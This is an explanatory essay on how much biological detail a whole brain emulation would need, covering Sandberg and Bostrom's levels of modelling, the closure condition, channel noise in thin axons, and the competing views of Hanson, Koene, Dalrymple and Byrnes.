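# How much biological detail a simulation of the human mind needs

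## What does it mean to simulate a mind at a chosen level of detail?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of an entire brain. Neuroscientists have built models of all or part of the worm, fly, fish and rodent brains, and a crude model at human scale. None of them is yet faithful to the biology, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's lay companion to a 2025 survey of the field. Every such model leaves things out. A brain can be described as a network of cells, a chemical system or a very large collection of atoms, so a modeller has to choose how much detail to include. Some researchers hold that a model of the neurons and their connections would think as a human does. Others hold that it would fail without the brain's chemistry, supporting cells, history of growth or living material.

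### The parts of a brain

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that sends them. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, protein pores in the membrane called ion channels open, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse is called a spike, and most neurons use spikes to signal to one another.

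A spike runs down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres and shifts the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of that shift is the strength of the synapse. A single mammalian neuron has between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

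A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers have completed connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Nearly all of these maps are made with electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells well but their molecules poorly, so a connectome usually lacks molecular details such as which receptors are at a given synapse.

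Neuromodulators, glial cells and plasticity also affect what neurons do. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, act more slowly and broadly than ordinary synaptic signals. They change how neurons and synapses respond, so the same input can produce a different output. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, supply neurons with energy, regulate the fluid around them and influence synapses, though how much they contribute to the brain's computing is unclear. Plasticity is the capacity of synapses and neurons to change with use. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think the lasting ones underlie learning and memory. A plasticity rule describes when these changes happen. In one well-known rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed.

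### Simulation and emulation

The modern discussion starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute known in the field as the roadmap. The report borrows the word "emulation" from computer science and distinguishes it from "simulation". A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of that behavior.

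A footnote defines simulation and emulation formally. A brain has a state x(t) that changes according to its inputs I and its dynamics f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on that state. A model simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain if it also has the same dynamics f, under a one-to-one mapping between the model's states and the brain's.

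Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, and many quite different systems could produce the same pages, so the data don't constrain the simulation's answers about anything the diary leaves out.

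No simulation of a brain could strictly meet the formal definition. Chaotic systems amplify tiny differences in their starting states, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so any copy would drift away from its original. But brains are also noisy, and even if a brain could start twice from the same state, it would not behave identically both times. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

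Whether a model is an emulation or only a simulation depends on the level of detail being considered. A network of simplified neurons emulates the brain at the level of spikes if each spike leads to the next as it does in the brain. The same network is only a simulation at the level of ion channels, because it calculates spikes with a formula instead of modeling the channels that produce them.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set minimum requirements for what they call a "minimal brain emulation". It needs a complete connectome with verified synapses, and diverse cell types, possibly including non-neuronal ones. Each neuron must have several compartments, so that its branches can behave differently from its cell body. Connections must grow and disappear as well as change in strength, several neuromodulator systems must interact with feedback, and the time steps must be short enough to follow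 fast events inside cells. They reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They treat accuracy as a separate, quantitative matter, so a model can meet these requirements without being accurate.

This list defines how the authors use a word. They offer no experiment to show that a model below this minimum level of detail would fail to think, and they describe the question of which biological details are essential as strictly empirical. By their standard, a model made only of neurons and fixed connections is a simulation, no matter what it can do. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the same model would count as an emulation if it contained all the relevant causes.

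They also hypothesize that one can build an emulation without knowing how a brain produces thought. A modeller would need a database of the parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, and the behaviour of the whole would follow. They concede that someone must still understand enough to know which data to include.

### The ladder of levels

The roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. One participant, John Fiala, proposed a series of levels at which a model might represent a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopted it with some changes. From level 4 downwards, each level contains everything in the level above it.

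| Level | What the model keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level representations of information and operations on them, as in classic AI | The brain's anatomy |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each region as one functional module, with the connections typical of the species | Everything inside a region |
| 3. Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity as an average over time | The timing of individual spikes |
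| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes, the firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses | Ion channels, membrane currents and most of the neuron's shape |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages across the parts of each neuron, and states of modulation | The chemistry that sustains and alters these |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism | Proteins and the activity of genes |
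| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | How proteins join into larger complexes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The structure of those complexes | Where in the cell they sit |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's internal geometry | The random motion of single molecules |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and chance behaviour of each molecule | Quantum effects |
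| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Nothing that current chemistry recognises |

A more detailed simulation depends less on knowing what each part of the brain computes, but the computing power it needs rises steeply. Physicists understand the motion of molecules well, but a brain has a great many molecules to simulate. A model of whole brain regions needs far less computing power and data, but its author must already know what each region computes, which no one currently does.

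An informal poll at the workshop found a near-consensus that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed models. Another two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. The poll is weak evidence because people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are more likely than most to think it feasible.

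Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who was one of the thirteen, told Muehlhauser in a 2014 interview that he expected a mixture of levels. He thought spike timing would often be enough, and pointed to Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, a device that stands in for part of the brain's memory system and handles only patterns of spikes. In some places a model might need more detail, for instance to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He called this strictly a hunch. He also complained that the 2008 report was not a real roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and neglected how to work out a piece of tissue's function from the signals that enter and leave it.

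Koene distinguishes the detail that researchers must measure from the detail that the finished model must contain. The ladder combines the two. Researchers might have to count the receptors at a synapse to estimate its strength, but they could then leave the count out of the model and keep only the strength. So a finding that a molecule affects synapses does not by itself show that the model must include that molecule.

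The phrase "neuron-level model" covers a stretch of this ladder. It means a model whose variables are the electrical states of neurons and the strengths of their connections, with no molecules in it. The simplest kind uses point neurons, which have no shape or branches. A standard example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage u obeys

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage u leaks back towards its resting value u_rest. The model describes the whole cell with this equation and one rule: when u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

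A compartment model divides the neuron into several electrically linked pieces, each with its own voltage, so that a branch can respond to its own inputs before the cell body does. Such models often use the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which represent ion channels only as numbers for how easily current passes. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, although some models use thousands. Evidence that branches compute separately counts against point neurons (level 4) but not against compartment models (level 5). Either kind of model can keep its synaptic strengths fixed or include a plasticity rule that changes them.

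### When a model can ignore the level below

Whether any level on the ladder suffices depends on a condition called scale separation. Let x be the complete, detailed state of a system, and let F be the law that advances it by one step, so that x becomes F(x). Let m be a rule that discards detail. It might, for example, keep the voltage of each neuron and throw away the position of each molecule. A model built from the remaining quantities can stand on its own if there is a higher-level law G, which uses those quantities alone, such that

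m(F(x)) ≈ G(m(x))

for every state the system is likely to enter. The left side lets the full system run for a step and then discards the detail. The right side discards the detail first and then applies the simpler law. Scale separation holds when both routes arrive at nearly the same place. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, call this condition closure, and distinguish a strict form, in which the two sides are equal, from an approximate one. Put as a test, it requires that any two detailed states that look alike after the discarding still look alike one step later.

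An emulator for an old game console illustrates the condition. It lets a modern computer run the console's games without modeling the console's electrons. Suppose the console's chips treat any voltage below one volt as a 0 and any voltage above two volts as a 1. A component that turns a 0 into a 1 might receive an input of 0.3 volts or 0.6 volts, and billions of arrangements of electrons could produce either. In every case, the output settles well above two volts before the next tick of the console's clock, so the next logic state is 1. Here x is the state of all the electrons, m maps that state to 0s and 1s, and G is the chip's logic table together with whatever the player presses. Since the next logic state depends only on the present one and the player's input, an emulator that stores the bits and applies G will run the game correctly.

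Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, treat this independence as what makes something software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level causally closed when setting its variables is enough to determine what happens to others at that level.

Even for emulating a game console, the right level of detail depends on the use. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulator may need a detailed simulation of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. They also contrast lasers with turbulent fluids. One can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following its atoms, because the two processes run on scales that are orders of magnitude apart. Turbulent fluid has no such gap, so predicting its large-scale behavior requires simulating the small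 scale as well.

Engineers designed the console's chips so that closure would hold, but nobody designed the brain, so researchers have to discover whether it is closed at any given level. Rosas and colleagues sketch a reason to expect some closed levels in living things. An organism survives by controlling its body and surroundings, and it is far easier to control aggregate quantities such as temperature than the motion of single molecules. Koene made a related point to Muehlhauser. He thinks the brain's use of bursts of spikes and redundant groups of neurons makes its signals more reliable, much as the two voltage ranges do in a chip. Even if both arguments are right, researchers would still have to find out which levels of the brain are closed.

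However, Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can grow into a difference in behaviour. This is a problem for an m that averages over whole populations of neurons, as level 3 does, but it has no bearing on whether a model can ignore the molecules inside each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom think a break might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal and strength could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no break exists at any workable level.

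A modeller can sometimes repair a failure of closure without moving down to the next level. For example, two brains could have identical voltages and synapses, but one could have more dopamine. Their activity may differ within seconds, so an m that keeps only voltages and synapses fails the test. Adding the dopamine concentration in each region might repair it, and this would take only a few extra numbers and no model of the individual molecules. Much of the dispute over biological detail is about which repairs of this kind a neuron-level model needs, and whether it needs so many that it is no longer a neuron-level model.

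### Three goals

Closure alone is too easy to satisfy. Liu and Zhang point out that a rule that lumps every detailed state into one passes such consistency tests perfectly but describes nothing. The quantities that m keeps must include whatever the modeller wants to reproduce, and people who talk about simulating a mind mean at least three different things by it.

One aim is to simulate human-like cognition in general. Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation that achieves this a species-generic emulation. It shows the full range of behaviour typical of humans and has the full human capacity to learn. Such a model has to get the general laws right, but its particular settings can come from anywhere in the normal human range, which is wide. Someone who has just drunk three cups of coffee has altered brain chemistry and still thinks as a human does. This suggests that human thought tolerates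 some error in the chemistry, but not that it would continue if the chemistry were removed.

A second aim is to reproduce the mind of one particular person. To meet this aim, the model's activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the model must retain most of the person's memories and skills. The general laws may be the same as before, but the settings must come from a single brain, and an error that leaves the model recognisably human could still make it a different person. At the workshop, Fiala thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and other participants said at least level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and the survival of the original person as further criteria but do not examine them.

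A third aim is human-level AI, which can have any internal design. Large language models have almost nothing in common with brain tissue, yet Schons, who classes them as simulations, notes that they already surpass people at many cognitive tasks. If no neuron-level model could reproduce human thought, we would learn something about how brains work, but that would set no limit on what a machine of another design can do. Likewise, if such a machine reached human level, that would not show that a neuron-level model of a brain would think.

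## Why might neurons and their connections be enough?

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a brain model can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. His reason is that the brain is a signal processor, meaning that its function is to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Any physical signal processor has far more degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than it has signals. A telephone line carries one varying voltage, but the wire also has a temperature, a shape and many vibrating atoms. If those variations leaked into the voltage, the person at the other end would hear noise. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate from the rest of its physical state, which Hanson calls decoupling.

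Engineers decouple signals on purpose, and Hanson thinks natural selection had to do the same because brains were under heavy pressure to perform particular functions. Nothing designed the weather to process signals, so he wouldn't expect a weather model to work with so few variables. He allows an exception for systems that use randomness to process signals, which may couple their signals to almost any source of noise.

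If the brain is decoupled in this sense, it meets the closure condition at some level well above its molecules, and a model of a brain cell can be fairly simple. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson writes that such a model has to take input signals, change its internal state and send output signals, but can omit the machinery that cells use to reproduce and defend themselves. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he adds that most brain signals appear to be spikes, which are easy to identify and well isolated from other physical variables. He also treats a brain's signal processing as the sum of what its cells do, so good models of the cells, properly connected, would give a good model of the brain. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a modeller needs to understand how each type of cell processes signals but not why the arrangement works at higher levels.

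As evidence, Hanson cites artificial ears, which about 200,000 people used when he wrote and which don't model the tissue of a natural ear. He also notes that people keep most of their abilities after a knock on the head, or with moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He wants emulations that could do most human jobs, a much looser standard than reproducing a particular person, and says the equivalent of a mildly drugged brain would be good enough.

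### Did evolution keep the signals separate?

Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer, thinks Hanson relies too heavily on the comparison with electronics. Engineers build computers to a specification that sets out which details matter, but the brain has no such specification. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee argues that natural selection produces designs whether or not they are mathematically tractable, so brains probably have some features that computers cannot simulate efficiently. He also rejects the example of the artificial ear. Engineers could build a substitute without copying the ear's cells because they had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, but they have no comparable knowledge of what most of the brain does.

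Lee's own example was protein folding. Biologists knew the parts of a protein and the forces between them, yet he thought computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins without simulating the motion of their atoms. So there can be a shortcut to predicting a natural system even when simulating it from the bottom up would take a great deal of computation. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known protein structures, and no comparable collection pairs brain scans with what the brains went on to do.

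Bryan Caplan, another economist, complained in a post for Econlib (2012) that Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors are only tautologies. If every system with inputs and outputs counts as a signal processor, we learn nothing about the brain's insides by calling it one. Hanson's definition in *Signal Mappers Decouple* is narrower, since it excludes the weather. But under it, someone has to show that the brain's signals are few and well separated.

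Selection for reliable behaviour gives some reason to expect separation, because an animal whose choices changed with every small fluctuation in its cells would probably not live long. But reliable behaviour doesn't require all the signals to be electrical or confined to synapses. If a chemical diffusing between cells happened to carry useful information, brains could have evolved to use it as a signal. Hanson's argument therefore supports a short list of relevant variables but doesn't establish which variables belong on it. The evidence from drugs has a similar gap. A drugged brain still has all its receptors, pumps and glial cells, and some of them may be compensating for the drug in ways that a model without any chemistry could not.

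### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another argument for ignoring a neuron's interior relies on a thought experiment instead of evolution. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, a little at a time. At each stage, the surgeon checks that the simulation behaves like the tissue it replaces.

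Suppose a device replaces one neuron in a person's brain. For every possible history of everything the neuron could receive from its surroundings, the device sends out everything the neuron would have sent, or produces each output with the same probability if the neuron is noisy. The neighbouring cells receive exactly what they would have received before, so they behave as before, and so do the muscles at the end of the chain. The same is true when a second neuron is replaced, then a third. After about 86 billion replacements there are no neurons left, and the person still walks and talks in the same way. Philosophers have used similar stories to argue about whether the result would be conscious, which is a separate question.

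The conclusion follows if the devices are exact, so the argument depends entirely on that premise. "Everything" includes any chemical the neuron releases into the surrounding fluid and any effect it has on nearby glial cells. A device that reproduced only spikes would pass a test that recorded only spikes, but the neighbours would lose whatever else the neuron used to send them. "Every possible history" is also a demanding condition, because a neuron's response may depend on input it received hours earlier.

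The argument also sets no limit on how complicated the device must be. A device that fully simulated the neuron's proteins would satisfy the premise as well as one that used a single equation. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that behaviour depends on what neurons do, not on what they are made of. Justifying a neuron-level model also requires showing that a simple device can match a neuron's inputs and outputs.

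Real devices would also be slightly wrong, and errors they share would add up more than random ones. Suppose 10,000 similar neurons drive the same target, and each replacement fires 5% too often or 5% too rarely, at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.05% (5% divided by the square root of 10,000). If every replacement fires 5% too often, the total is off by 5%. A modeller who fits one model to each cell type risks shared errors, because any mistake in the model appears in every cell of that type. Lee expects small inaccuracies to grow across the brain as they do in a weather forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, would work better for random errors than for shared ones.

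Koene told Muehlhauser that Berger's hippocampal prosthesis is a proof of principle for replacing parts of the brain. Berger's method treats a piece of tissue as a black box and fits a formula that predicts its output from its recent input. The formula is a Volterra expansion, which begins

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

Here x is the input, and a and b count back in time. The first sum gives the effect of each past input on its own, and the double sum gives the effect of pairs of inputs that arrive at different moments. The fitted numbers k can capture quite complicated behaviour without representing ion channels. But the formula covers only the signals that someone chose to record, and only as far back in time as the sums extend. Koene accepts that the choice of signals is the important step. An engineer testing an unknown chip would record its voltages and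 ignore its heat, and Koene thinks neuroscientists have to make the same kind of decision about tissue.

### Noise and individual molecules

Molecules in a warm brain are always moving at random, so ion channels open and close partly by chance. People can still recognise faces and finish sentences, which suggests that thinking does not depend on the state of any particular molecule.

Averaging explains how this can work. Suppose a patch of membrane has N channels, and each is open with probability p, independently of the others. On average Np channels are open, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1−p)). The size of the fluctuation relative to the average is then

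√((1−p)/(Np)),

a formula given by White, Rubinstein and Kay (2000), in *Channel noise in neurons*. With 10,000 channels and p = 0.1, an average of 1,000 are open and the standard deviation is 30, or 3%. Opening one extra channel changes the total by a tenth of a percent, which is lost among the ordinary fluctuations. A model that keeps only the average current would be nearly right. With 100 channels, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so the current typically fluctuates by 30%.

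A neuron often has tens of thousands of channels, but White and colleagues report that channel noise affects the behaviour of modelled neurons even when there are more than 10,000. One reason is that relative noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many. Another is that much of the important noise occurs while the neuron is close to its resting voltage and few channels are open. If the probability that a channel is open is 0.001 instead of 0.1, 10,000 channels give an average of 10 open and a relative fluctuation of about 32%. Sodium channels also amplify one another's effects, because when a few open by chance, they raise the voltage, which makes others more likely to open. In one set of simulations that White and colleagues describe, a patch of resting membrane with more than 20,000 sodium channels stayed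 silent, while smaller patches sometimes fired spikes with no input.

Averaging over ion channels fails most clearly in thin axons. If a square micrometre of membrane has 60 sodium channels, a stretch of axon one micrometre long and 0.1 micrometres across has only about 19. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated such axons in 2005, and the database BioNumbers quotes their finding that spontaneous spikes start to appear in significant numbers at diameters of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. The prolonged opening of one sodium channel can start a spike, so a random event in a single molecule can send a signal to other neurons.

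Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, then simulated how spikes change as they travel along an axon. They gave the axon the same input many times, varying only the random behaviour of its channels. In a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres across, about one extra spike appeared each second. Spike timing varied by 0.38 milliseconds where the spike started and by about 0.6 milliseconds after two millimetres. The information each spike carried fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 over the same distance. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, and axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. In axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, spontaneous spikes were frequent enough to disrupt communication.

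These are simulations, because axons this thin are very hard to record from, but they concern ordinary brain wiring. Parallel fibres, which are axons in the cerebellum, average 0.2 micrometres across, and the side branches that link nearby neurons in the cortex average 0.3. Faisal and Laughlin note that the lower limit they calculated for axon diameter matches the thinnest axons that anatomists find across species. The noise may affect synapses too. According to *Axonal noise as a source of synaptic variability*, random channel openings can change a spike's height by up to 20 millivolts and its width by up to half a millisecond as it travels along a thin pain-sensing fibre. Most neuron-level models leave out this variation and treat every spike as identical.

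So a model that keeps only average currents can get the behaviour of thin axons wrong, but it doesn't need to track every channel to fix this. Chance channel openings carry no information from the past that the brain could use, so a modeller could add extra spikes and timing errors at random, at rates that depend on the axon's thickness. The higher-level law would then give probabilities instead of a definite next state. Removing the noise altogether would be a mistake, because some of it may be useful. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, report that spikes fail to trigger neurotransmitter release more often than not, and that this variability can improve information transmission in some restricted conditions.

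The noise argument is a good reason to leave single molecules and quantum effects out of a simulation, but not to leave out the concentrations of chemicals or the activity of genes. A modeller can ignore which of the 10,000 channels are open, but not how many channels there are. Doubling their number would raise the average number open from 1,000 to 2,000, far outside the noise, and a neuron can change its channel numbers by making more protein. Even a single molecule can matter if the cell protects its state, as it does with DNA. Human cells have only two copies of most genes, yet strong chemical bonds and repair enzymes preserve the sequence for decades in the same warm, noisy surroundings.

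### Fast thoughts and slow chemistry

Another argument for leaving out chemistry is that thought is too fast for most of it to play a part. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, makes this argument in a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further. Any other signal must therefore be electrical, and the voltage differences in brain tissue lie across membranes. Dalrymple concludes that cognitive processing depends on membranes and synapses, and that a modeller can ignore most of what is inside the cell.

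Dalrymple thinks a simulation would need more than a wiring diagram. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, including the ion channels and receptors that convert chemical signals into voltages, and he thinks at least dozens of them differ enough to affect how a neuron processes information. A scan would have to measure the density of each kind throughout every neuron. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that there may be only a few hundred cell types and that a neuron's shape is enough to identify its type. Dalrymple doubts this because he thinks learning changes the receptors at individual synapses.

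The speed argument covers whatever must happen within a single quick reaction, but a slow chemical process can still determine how the fast machinery responds an hour later. Over a few seconds, a modeller can treat the slow process as a fixed setting, but a model that runs for a day needs a rule for how the setting changes. Another participant in the dialogue raised a related objection about glial cells, which influence synapses and the speed of electrical signals. Dalrymple agreed that the model might need them. He put the chance that membrane proteins would block the project at about 70%, and the chance that glial cells would block it at about 30%.

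### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms work, is pessimistic about emulating a brain by copying its neurons without knowing their purpose. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) describes cases where this approach would probably miss something. It would produce a vast list of each neuron's properties and connections, with no account of what any of it is for. Byrnes is more hopeful about an approach in which researchers work out the brain's learning algorithms, write them as readable code and then fill in one person's data from a scan. He agrees with Hanson's side that both approaches should start by mapping a human connectome.

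One of his examples is milk release in nursing mothers. Every few minutes during suckling, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires together and sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells, so physiologists couldn't see how they synchronised, and it took about twenty years to build an explanation. In a computer model from 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A model with only spikes and synapses would have left out this mechanism. Yet the cells' function is easy to describe, since they release regular pulses of oxytocin during suckling.

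In another example, a rat that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that taste in future. It won't form the aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in a region of the cortex. Both start after 15 to 30 minutes, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds of input mattered would see these neurons respond differently to apparently identical inputs.

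Byrnes also suspects that the brain has many more kinds of components than people hope. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites. Copying neurons looks attractive if the brain makes thousands of circuits from a few standard components, because a modeller can then study the components and ignore the circuits. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many kinds of components as circuit designs. He argues that there can be at most a few thousand circuit designs, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body. But the same genes have to specify the components, so a similar limit ought to apply to them.

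His most general example is metabotropic receptors, a large class of receptors. When a chemical binds to one, it starts a chain of reactions inside the cell that can alter the plasticity rule, gene activity or the production of other signalling chemicals, over almost any length of time. Byrnes thinks a modeller would have to work out these chains experimentally for every neuron that has them.

Not all of these cases matter for every goal. A model could presumably do mathematics without releasing milk or learning to avoid a food, and Byrnes concedes that taste aversion may not be important in itself. He worries more about diagnosing errors. If a simulated brain behaves wrongly, researchers who don't know what its parts do can't tell whether the cause is a missing gene, a bad scan or a programming error. If they know what a component does, they can judge what the model loses without it and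 look for a simpler substitute.

Defenders of copying can reply that the modeller doesn't need to guess the list of mechanisms. Hanson asks only for decent models of each cell type as a signal processor, and researchers can fit such models to recordings. A missing mechanism should then show up as a failed prediction. Dalrymple proposes testing models this way with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from human cells. Researchers would record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. If it didn't, they could change the model or the scanning method and try again.

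The reply is persuasive, since fitting can account for the effects of a lot of chemistry that nobody understands, but it has limits. Organoids don't perform any task, so there is no behaviour to check. A participant in the dialogue feared that modellers would adjust parameters endlessly and that a very good fit would hide a bad model. A formula with enough adjustable parameters can match a ten-minute recording but miss a process that takes eight hours. Longer recordings, or tests with drugs and inputs that the modeller didn't use for fitting, would reveal some of these failures.

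One commenter on Byrnes's post wanted to skip the cell models too. He suggested recording everything a mouse senses and does, then training an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. The result might be a useful imitation, but it would be only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

### Which molecular data would still be needed

Koene, who takes a middle position, told Muehlhauser that he considers it fairly unlikely that anyone will need to map all the proteins or other molecules throughout a brain. But he expects researchers to study them thoroughly in representative samples, to learn how features that microscopes can measure throughout the brain, such as the size and shape of a synapse, relate to the numbers the model needs. For the whole brain, he would collect many electrical recordings and a map detailed enough to show small axons and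 individual synapses. He would like neuroscientists to identify every type of receptor and protein involved in brain function, but he says the model may not need all of that knowledge if the maps and recordings are good enough.

Dalrymple would measure far more than this, because he wants the protein densities of each neuron. The disagreement is partly about whether a synapse's shape predicts its chemistry. If large synapses reliably have more receptors than small ones, a modeller could use Koene's samples to estimate the receptors from the map. But if learning can give two synapses of the same size very different receptors, those estimates would be right on average but wrong for the particular person, and the scan would have to include the molecules.

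Koene also proposed an experiment that bears on most of the arguments above. Researchers would divide a piece of neural tissue into small subsystems, work out what each one does with its inputs, map the connections between them, and test whether the reassembled model behaves like the original tissue. He suggested starting with the retina or a very small animal, because it is hard to tell whether a model of an arbitrary piece of brain works correctly.

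## How much of the detail inside a neuron changes what a network does?

Neuroscientists have tested how simple a model neuron can be by fitting reduced models to single neurons, and by building the same network once with detailed neurons and once with simple ones. The reduced models often do well under the conditions they were fitted to, but do worse when those conditions change.

### Neuron models and their costs

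The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is among the cheapest models that produce spikes. To run it, a computer divides time into short steps and moves the voltage a little at each one. If the modeller measures voltage from its resting value and expresses the input as a voltage too, a step of length Δt is

u ← u + (Δt/τ)(I − u)

followed by a check on whether u has reached the threshold. The ratio Δt/τ never changes, so each step takes four operations: a subtraction, a multiplication, an addition and a comparison. Steps of one millisecond therefore cost 4 operations per millisecond of simulated time, and steps of a tenth of a millisecond cost 40. Zanichelli and colleagues report the same range. At this price the model leaves out some common behaviour, such as firing in bursts.

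Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a recovery variable, w:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − w + I

dw/dt = a(bv − w)

When the voltage v reaches 30 millivolts, the model records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to w. The squared term makes the voltage rise rapidly once it is high enough, and w slows its rise after a spike. Adjusting a, b, c and d can produce regular firing, bursts and other patterns seen in real neurons. The model needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run coarsely, and hundreds or thousands when run accurately. Its behaviour can change with the size of the time step, and its variables don't correspond to particular ion channels.

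The Hodgkin-Huxley equations do represent the channels, as populations:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after the input I are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each g is the largest conductance that a current can have, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, for example

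dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α and β are the rates at which gates open and close at a given voltage. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly, sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. The spike and its threshold both come out of the equations, so the modeller doesn't need a separate rule for them. A single neuron of this kind takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

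A compartment model gives each piece of the neuron its own copy of such equations and links the pieces. For piece j,

C_j dV_j/dt = I_j − (channel currents in j) + Σ g_jk(V_k − V_j)

The sum is the current that flows in from neighbouring compartments, which depends on the difference in voltage. A branch can now produce a local spike while the cell body stays quiet, and a spike at the cell body can travel back into the dendrites. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. If each compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond, five need 5,000 and a thousand need a million, which is 25,000 times as many as the most finely stepped integrate-and-fire neuron above. With 86 billion neurons to simulate, modellers have a strong reason to prefer the simplest model that works.

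Simulating a neuron atom by atom is not feasible. Atomic simulations cover a few microseconds at most, even on specialised hardware, while ion channels can take milliseconds or seconds to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect these simulations to contribute indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

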